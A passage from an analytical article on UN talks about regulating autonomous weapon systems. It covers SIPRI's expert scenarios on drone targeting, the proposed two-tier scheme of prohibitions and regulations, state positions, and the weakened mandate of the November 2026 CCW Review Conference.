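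- The basic model clears trenches. It uses deep learning, a form of machine learning, to find people who are visibly armed and in uniform, with 85 per cent accuracy in clear weather and open surroundings and 65 per cent at night. It holds fire if it detects arms raised in surrender.
- Variation 1 uses facial recognition to find high-ranking officers from a library of photographs and videos. It is meant for populated areas, as a replacement for precision airstrikes.
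- Variation 2 attacks civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities and have therefore lost their legal protection for the time being. It looks for a weapon and an "offensive posture", and it uses software that infers emotion from faces, gestures and voices.

### Where the experts agreed and split

SIPRI first asked which targets an autonomous weapon system (AWS) may attack. Most participants tolerated the use of Alpha-100 against tanks in an area free of civilians, because a tank can be presumed to remain a lawful target for the whole flight. More than half would never allow an AWS to attack pick-up trucks that fighters had converted for military use, since a truck's status can change after launch.

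Participants split evenly on the basic Beta-100. Opponents thought the risk of killing wounded or surrendering soldiers was too high, because no list of data points can cover every way of surrendering. Supporters replied that the user, not the machine, assesses a soldier's status, and that the law allows some delay between that assessment and the strike. Several participants would not use such a weapon even if it were lawful, for ethical, human rights or policy reasons. Everyone rejected variation 2, though a few might reconsider if the drone reacted only to actions such as firing a weapon.

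The participants agreed that anyone using AWS near civilians must know the area well and be reasonably certain that it will not change materially after launch. Some concluded that AWS should not be used in populated areas. Others preferred to limit the duration and area of attacks, or would accept more risk for a target of high military value.

The third question was how predictable and controllable a weapon must be. Many participants considered 85 per cent accuracy too low in any context, while others would accept it if a drone that failed hit the ground without doing excessive harm. Participants agreed that a system with accuracy of 50 per cent or below would probably be indiscriminate in any context.

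The answers on machine learning were more surprising. An upgrade raised Alpha-100's accuracy from 85 to 95 per cent, but about half the experts considered the upgraded weapon off-limits because its decisions had become harder to explain. The group came closest to supporting a categorical ban on systems that keep learning after activation, because users could no longer predict how such a system would behave. The experts were divided on whether users must be able to supervise an attack until the last minute.

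The target, the surroundings and the system itself can each be hard to predict. Bruun found that most participants could accept one such uncertainty if the other factors were stable, but considered using the system problematic, if not impermissible, when there was more than one.

Bruun derives from this a common basis for both tiers that she calls human agency, meaning that users must be able to reasonably anticipate and control a weapon's behaviour and effects. Tier 1 could prohibit AWS that make this impossible in all circumstances, or whose use nobody can trace to the people responsible. Tier 2 could require users to know how the system performs and fails and how civilians move in and around the target area, and to settle who is responsible for what, from programmers to commanders. It could also limit risky combinations of targets, surroundings and technology.

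Bruun expects states to agree more easily on tier 2 than on tier 1. Her tier 1 proposal largely restores the words "anticipated and controlled", which the GGE had removed the year before. The exercise shows that lawyers from different camps can work with that test, but it gives the governments that rejected the test no new reason to accept it.

### A general in the city

The findings show how the two tiers would apply to variation 1, the drone with facial recognition, although Bruun does not report a separate conclusion about it. In SIPRI's scenario, State A wants to kill well-known commanders of State B, who work from cities.

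Under the prohibition that states adopted in 2023, the drone passes tier 1. A general is a combatant, and State A could use the drone against one at a remote headquarters with no civilians nearby, so the drone can be used lawfully. Under Bruun's test, the result depends on whether users can anticipate what facial-recognition software will do. The experts who rejected all machine learning for target recognition would prohibit the drone, while the others would move it to tier 2.

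State A would need to know how the software performs in a crowded street, and it cannot work that out from a single accuracy figure of 85 per cent. It would also need to know how often the software mistakes a stranger for the general. If that happens with one face in a hundred and the drone scans a thousand passers-by, it will flag about ten strangers and at most one general.

State A would then face the limit on combinations, because both the software and a city are hard to predict. A rule based on the majority view would probably confine the drone to the remote headquarters, which would defeat the drone's purpose. Some experts would still allow the strike in the city because killing a senior commander brings a large military advantage, and a small charge may harm fewer bystanders than the airstrike it replaces.

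This case therefore depends on tier 2, unless states ban machine learning or attacks on people in tier 1. If tier 2 is only a list of good practices, State A may send the drone into the city whenever its own lawyers conclude that IHL permits it.

### Does tier 1 add anything?

The wording of 2023 invites an objection to the whole idea of a first tier:

1. IHL already forbids the use of a weapon that nobody can use lawfully.
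2. Tier 1 forbids only such weapons.
3. A rule that forbids only what the law already forbids adds nothing.
4. Therefore tier 1 adds nothing.

Participants in the talks agree on the premise about existing law. The sentence adopted in 2023 and Bruun's working definition limit tier 1 to such weapons, but not every proposal does. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting AWS designed or used to target people directly, and allowing AWS to target only objects that are military by nature. IHL allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers, so a ban on anti-personnel AWS would be new law. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable AWS is closer to existing law, but it would give reviewers a criterion they could apply to a particular machine.

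Several states reject the claim that restating the law adds nothing. Austria and Mexico argued in 2023 that the purpose of the CCW is to continue codifying IHL, and that nobody should invoke IHL to block new requirements. In March 2026 Pakistan said that states should judge safeguards by whether they meet the challenges of this century, not by whether the words already appear in IHL, as Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Codification is useful when it specifies how a general duty applies to a new weapon. The 2023 sentence does not do that, so their argument supports a more specific tier 1 but does not justify the existing one.

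The United States accepts prohibitions that follow from IHL, and in March 2023 it submitted draft articles on that basis with five allies. It resists stricter prohibitions, partly because it thinks AWS can spare civilians. It argues that a precise weapon with a small charge may be the safer way to stop an attack in a populated area, so a ban on using AWS there could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective". Russia said in September 2026 that it saw no convincing arguments for any additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

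This position is somewhat circular. Tier 1 contained almost nothing in 2023 partly because the United States opposed more specific criteria and Russia wanted no sentence at all. The objection applies to the wording these states would accept, and much less to the two-tiered approach.

### What the GGE kept in 2026

The chair's rolling text also combined prohibitions with regulations. In the 2026 Yearbook, Bruun and colleagues list its five sections: a characterisation of LAWS, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure compliance, and accountability.

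The December 2025 version by the GGE on LAWS describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. These three verbs determine which weapons fall under either tier. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three, partly to keep guided missiles out. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others feared that "identify" would make the scope too narrow, but the word stayed in.

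Some language that states had rejected in 2023 returned. The section on accountability referred to a "chain of human command and control", according to Stop Killer Robots' statement *Box V* (2026). The section on other measures was weaker because it introduced them as steps states take "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete those words so that the text could become a binding instrument.

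The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, described its contents the following week, as the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026) records. The agreed elements include:

- a characterisation of LAWS;
- an affirmation that IHL applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
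- a requirement of "control and human judgment", with details of how people exercise them;
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

Tier 2 has grown since 2023, when states rejected the chair's proposed measures on risk and kept only training from the measures on accountability. It is less clear whether tier 1 has gained. The July draft had four paragraphs of prohibitions, which the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been deleted. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient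 basis for negotiations.

In den Bosch's summary mentions no ban on weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), had complained in August that states had not addressed such weapons in the text. The report also describes its contents as elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the states that agreed on these elements have still not agreed to make them law.

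## How the SIPRI Yearbook has judged the talks, and what followed

SIPRI covered autonomous weapons in the 2014 edition of its Yearbook and has done so in every edition since 2017. Each edition covers the previous year. The Yearbook attributes the deadlock in the talks mainly to the consensus rule and to a few states, above all Russia, that have used the rule to block proposals. In September 2025 SIPRI also compared the options states would have once the GGE's mandate ended. The Review Conference of November 2026 gave the GGE a new mandate but left open whether the result will be a treaty.

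### Authors and sources

The Yearbook's coverage of the subject grew from three pages in the 2017 edition to thirteen in the 2022 edition. Vincent Boulanin or Laura Bruun has written or co-written every account since 2019. Both also write the research that SIPRI presents to delegates, so they know the talks well but are not detached from them.

The Yearbook's accounts of the talks draw mostly on UN documents and recordings of the sessions. Boulanin's notes to the 2024 edition often give the time in the recording when a delegation spoke, so readers can check who opposed what. For the 2023 edition, Boulanin also interviewed a Chilean diplomat.

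Another regular source is the CCW Report, which Reaching Critical Will publishes during the sessions. It is useful because few others record what each delegation says, but its publisher campaigns for disarmament, and titles such as "Road to nowhere" show its view of the talks. This matters most in the 2023 Yearbook, where Boulanin states that the gap between states had narrowed and that many states and observers saw Russia's opposition as systematic and politically motivated. The only source in the notes for either judgement is an issue of the CCW Report. An advocate of new rules may well overestimate how close states are to agreeing on them, and may mistake a reasoned objection for obstruction.

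The 2025 edition relies on the CCW Report for much of its account of what states said about IHL. In a passage about the 2024 sessions, Palayer and Bruun also cite a March 2023 issue of the report for their statement that most states supported a particular description of LAWS.

### From "LAWS" to "AWS", and from arms control to AI

Until 2021 the Yearbook used the term "lethal" autonomous weapon systems, as the GGE's mandate does. Bruun dropped "lethal" in the 2022 edition to reflect an "emerging consensus" that lethality is not an intrinsic characteristic of these weapons. The reasoning is sound, since whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and an attack that kills nobody can still break the law. But there was no consensus, as Bruun reports in the same section that India, Israel and Russia wanted to keep the word. In 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States still did.

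The 2024 edition moved its coverage of the talks from the chapter on conventional arms control to one on AI, cyberspace and outer space because, according to Boulanin, governments had begun to treat AI as a security problem in its own right. In 2023 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, and the Netherlands launched the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. The new chapter lets readers compare the Geneva talks with these efforts, but it fits the GGE less well because the group's work covers autonomous weapons whether or not they use AI.

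### How a few states stopped the talks

The parties to the CCW normally hold a Review Conference every five years. To prepare for the one in December 2021, the GGE met for 20 days, more than in any earlier year. Its chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, proposed a political declaration to record what states had agreed and a new mandate to work towards an "instrument". India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought merely repeating the guiding principles would not be enough, and Russia wanted to renew the old mandate. The group adopted only a few paragraphs, and the chair issued the rest as a personal summary, which carries less weight.

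Delegates then worked out a compromise mandate informally, and the Review Conference adopted it. The GGE was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and it got ten days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations wanted 15 or 20. Sixteen states, including Brazil, Germany and South Africa, responded that those who invoke a veto "should do so responsibly and seldom". Boulanin later wrote that their statement condemned Russia without naming it.

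The next session opened in March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. Most delegations condemned the invasion. Russia asked for a postponement, partly because sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Delegations spent two of the five days debating whether and how to meet, until the chair made the session informal so that the normal rules of procedure no longer applied. At the July session, Russia repeatedly raised procedural points, often about the participation of civil society, and Cuba and India sometimes joined in. Boulanin judged that these interventions left much less time to discuss the proposals and eventually prevented substantive conclusions.

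A state can block the GGE without arguing against a proposal, by using up the few days the group has. The pattern predates the war. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recorded that in 2019 Russia alone opposed giving the group 30 days over the following two years, citing the convention's finances, and that the parties settled on 20 to 30 days.

### The case for existing law and for the CCW

Not every objection is a delaying tactic. According to Bruun and colleagues, some states hold that existing law is sufficient, and in 2025 they asked the GGE to continue technical exchanges and clarify how IHL applies to these weapons. A government that believes this has no reason to negotiate a treaty, and it does not abuse the consensus rule by using it to object. Even Russia, which opposed all new rules in 2021, said it could support a non-binding manual or compendium.

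Other states value the CCW because the main military powers take part in it. *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) draws on confidential interviews with officials from all the UN's regional groups. Many interviewees considered the support of the states most likely to use AWS essential, since rules that bind only other states would have little effect. Some distrusted majority votes in the General Assembly, which can give a false impression of global agreement. Several mentioned the worsening security situation. Finland, Poland, Ukraine and three other European states cited security when they announced that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

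Other interviewees replied that the consensus rule produces deadlock, and that a few powers with a poor record of complying with IHL should not have an outsized influence on its development. One of Blanchard and Goussac's own examples also weakens the case for the CCW. They note that Britain's support for the draft Convention on Cluster Munitions helped win over other states with stockpiles. States negotiated that convention outside the UN, so a military power can join a treaty even if it comes from a forum without the CCW's consensus rule.

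Blanchard and Goussac blame the lack of progress on too little political will and leadership, and say that states do have common ground. They are right that states agree on a good deal, including that the CCW is a suitable forum and that IHL is the main legal framework. But their explanation for the lack of progress is less convincing, because Russia and the United States are determined to oppose binding rules, and more leadership from Austria or Brazil would not change what they want.

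### Forecasts and votes

In the 2020 edition, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin considered whether states might leave the CCW and start a separate process, like the one that produced the cluster munitions treaty. They thought this would need a "champion state" to drive and finance it, and they could not see which state that would be.

Two years later, in October 2022, Austria delivered a joint statement on AWS at the UN General Assembly on behalf of 70 states, including the United States. It then led the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which the First Committee approved on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. The resolution asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect states' views. He repeated his call for a binding instrument in the resulting report of July 2024. A second resolution led to two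 days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Representatives of 96 states attended and could discuss matters that get little time in Geneva, such as the spread of AWS to armed groups and their use by police.

This makes the 2020 judgement only partly outdated. Austria has championed a discussion at the Assembly, not a separate negotiation. The United States, the United Kingdom and France supported the 2023 resolution on condition that it named the GGE as the main forum.

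Boulanin attached considerable weight to American support. In the 2023 edition he took the joint statement as a sign that even major military powers were willing to develop specific norms, which he called an important prerequisite for a formal process outside the CCW. In the 2024 edition he interpreted the three powers' votes as an admission that the stakes were too high to let the CCW become a "single point of failure". In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a third resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, but this time the United States voted against it. Bruun and colleagues suggest that the change of US administration was one reason. India, an opponent in 2023, neither voted against the new resolution nor abstained.

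The 2024 edition also gave December 2025 as the date of the next Review Conference, which met in November 2026. The earlier date was probably a slip, since Palayer and Bruun cite the same UN decision in the following edition and correctly say that the GGE has until 2026.

Their own forecast was the most perceptive in the series. They attributed the constructive mood of 2024 largely to the GGE not having to adopt a report that year, and warned that a consensus report reflecting the discussions was "far from guaranteed". The group did adopt one in September 2026, but in a weakened form. The 2026 edition made a more cautious forecast, which events could hardly have proved wrong. Bruun and colleagues found it unclear whether states could agree on the elements of an instrument, and expected the appeal of other forums to depend on whether the GGE could reach consensus on the way forward.

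### The routes SIPRI compared in 2025

Blanchard and Goussac do not recommend a single route. They observe that officials privately weigh many more options than the two the public debate seems to offer, negotiating a treaty or not negotiating one. A government has to decide what legal status the result should have, where to pursue it, under what procedure, and when.

| Forum | Who decides, and how | Possible results | Attraction | Drawback |
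|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Its 128 parties, by consensus | Protocol, legal guidance or political declaration | The military powers take part, and delegates know the subject | One state can block a decision, and the focus is on IHL |
| UN General Assembly | All UN members, by majority if necessary | Treaty, resolutions or a governance framework | Nearly every state belongs, and it can discuss human rights and security | States have no agreed long-term aim for it |
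| Other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council | Depends on the body | Resolutions or a governance framework | Human rights law gets more attention | The link with the GGE's work is unclear |
| Outside the UN | The states that join, under rules they choose | Treaty, declaration, guidance or framework | Flexible, with the bans on mines and cluster munitions as models | Less legitimacy, and important states may stay away |

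On legal status, the interviewees expected a treaty to have the greatest impact, but thought one unlikely soon because of geopolitical tension and the consensus rule. A political declaration would be more flexible and could be a step towards a treaty, although governments might treat it as the final outcome. A manual on how IHL applies to AWS would help military lawyers without creating new law, but might reflect only the practice of richer countries. A standing panel of experts would be the easiest option for states to agree on. It would set no rules, but could monitor the technology and keep talks going during a stalemate.

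Officials also disagreed about timing. Some thought a treaty could take another decade. Others thought only a notorious incident would move states to act, as Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 had done. Some feared that early rules would miss the most common uses of AWS. They agreed that nobody should settle the next step before the GGE's mandate expired at the end of 2026.

Blanchard and Goussac make three recommendations. States should consider all the options when forming a national position and be as open as they can about that position. States that want an instrument of any kind, in any forum, should build on the GGE's rolling text. Policy on AWS should take account of the risks these weapons share with other military uses of AI, such as software that recommends targets to a commander.

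The advice on the rolling text is the most practical of the three. A large and varied group of states had worked on the text, and diplomats already treated it as the record of their views, so a new forum would not have to start over on definitions. In September 2025, 42 CCW parties said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its elements. But the chair wrote the text to win consensus, so states that took it elsewhere would inherit concessions made to governments that might not join them, unless they reopened those passages.

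### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what should follow the GGE's report. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. A clear majority of states nevertheless supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen were prepared to accept a one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* takes its title from the campaign's own mid-week count.

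The wording then weakened in closed meetings. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the changes:

- By Thursday evening the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
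- During the night this became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption.
- At around 2:00 on Saturday the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

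The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of his account rely on what delegates said in the corridors, including a report that the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. News coverage supports the main points. The Associated Press, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026), reported that countries had committed to developing regulations by 2028 and that Russia's opposition had weakened the result. CNA (2026), under the same headline, named the United States as well as Russia, and noted that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

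Campaigners harshly criticised the outcome. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The full headline of the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) includes the line "We must take the issue elsewhere." Løvold draws the same conclusion, because Russia and the United States can still veto any move towards binding rules in the CCW.

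Comparing the mandates gives a more favourable reading. In 2021 states asked the GGE to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". Now they have asked for the instrument itself. Blanchard and Goussac found the same division among officials a year earlier, with some judging each result on its own merits and others thinking that even a modest step gave them something to build on. The record since 2021 partly supports the second group. However, the verb that Russia accepted in 2026, "elaborate", was already in the 2021 mandate, and each step has taken two or three years without settling whether the rules will be binding.

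SIPRI claims that the choice between a treaty and no treaty is a false one. The night's drafts did include an option between the two, an instrument that would be partly binding and presumed to become a protocol, but states found it no easier to agree on. That wording was gone by about 2:00, and Russia reportedly then objected even to negotiating an instrument whose legal status was open.

The outcome makes it harder to decide whether to leave the CCW. Many states had held back in New York to avoid prejudging the GGE's work. An outright failure in Geneva would have removed that reason to wait, but a weak mandate with a 2028 target allows them to keep waiting. States that leave can follow Blanchard and Goussac's advice and take the rolling text with them, but they will have to choose between the December 2025 version, which has fuller prohibitions, and the September 2026 report, which Russia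 and the United States have accepted.
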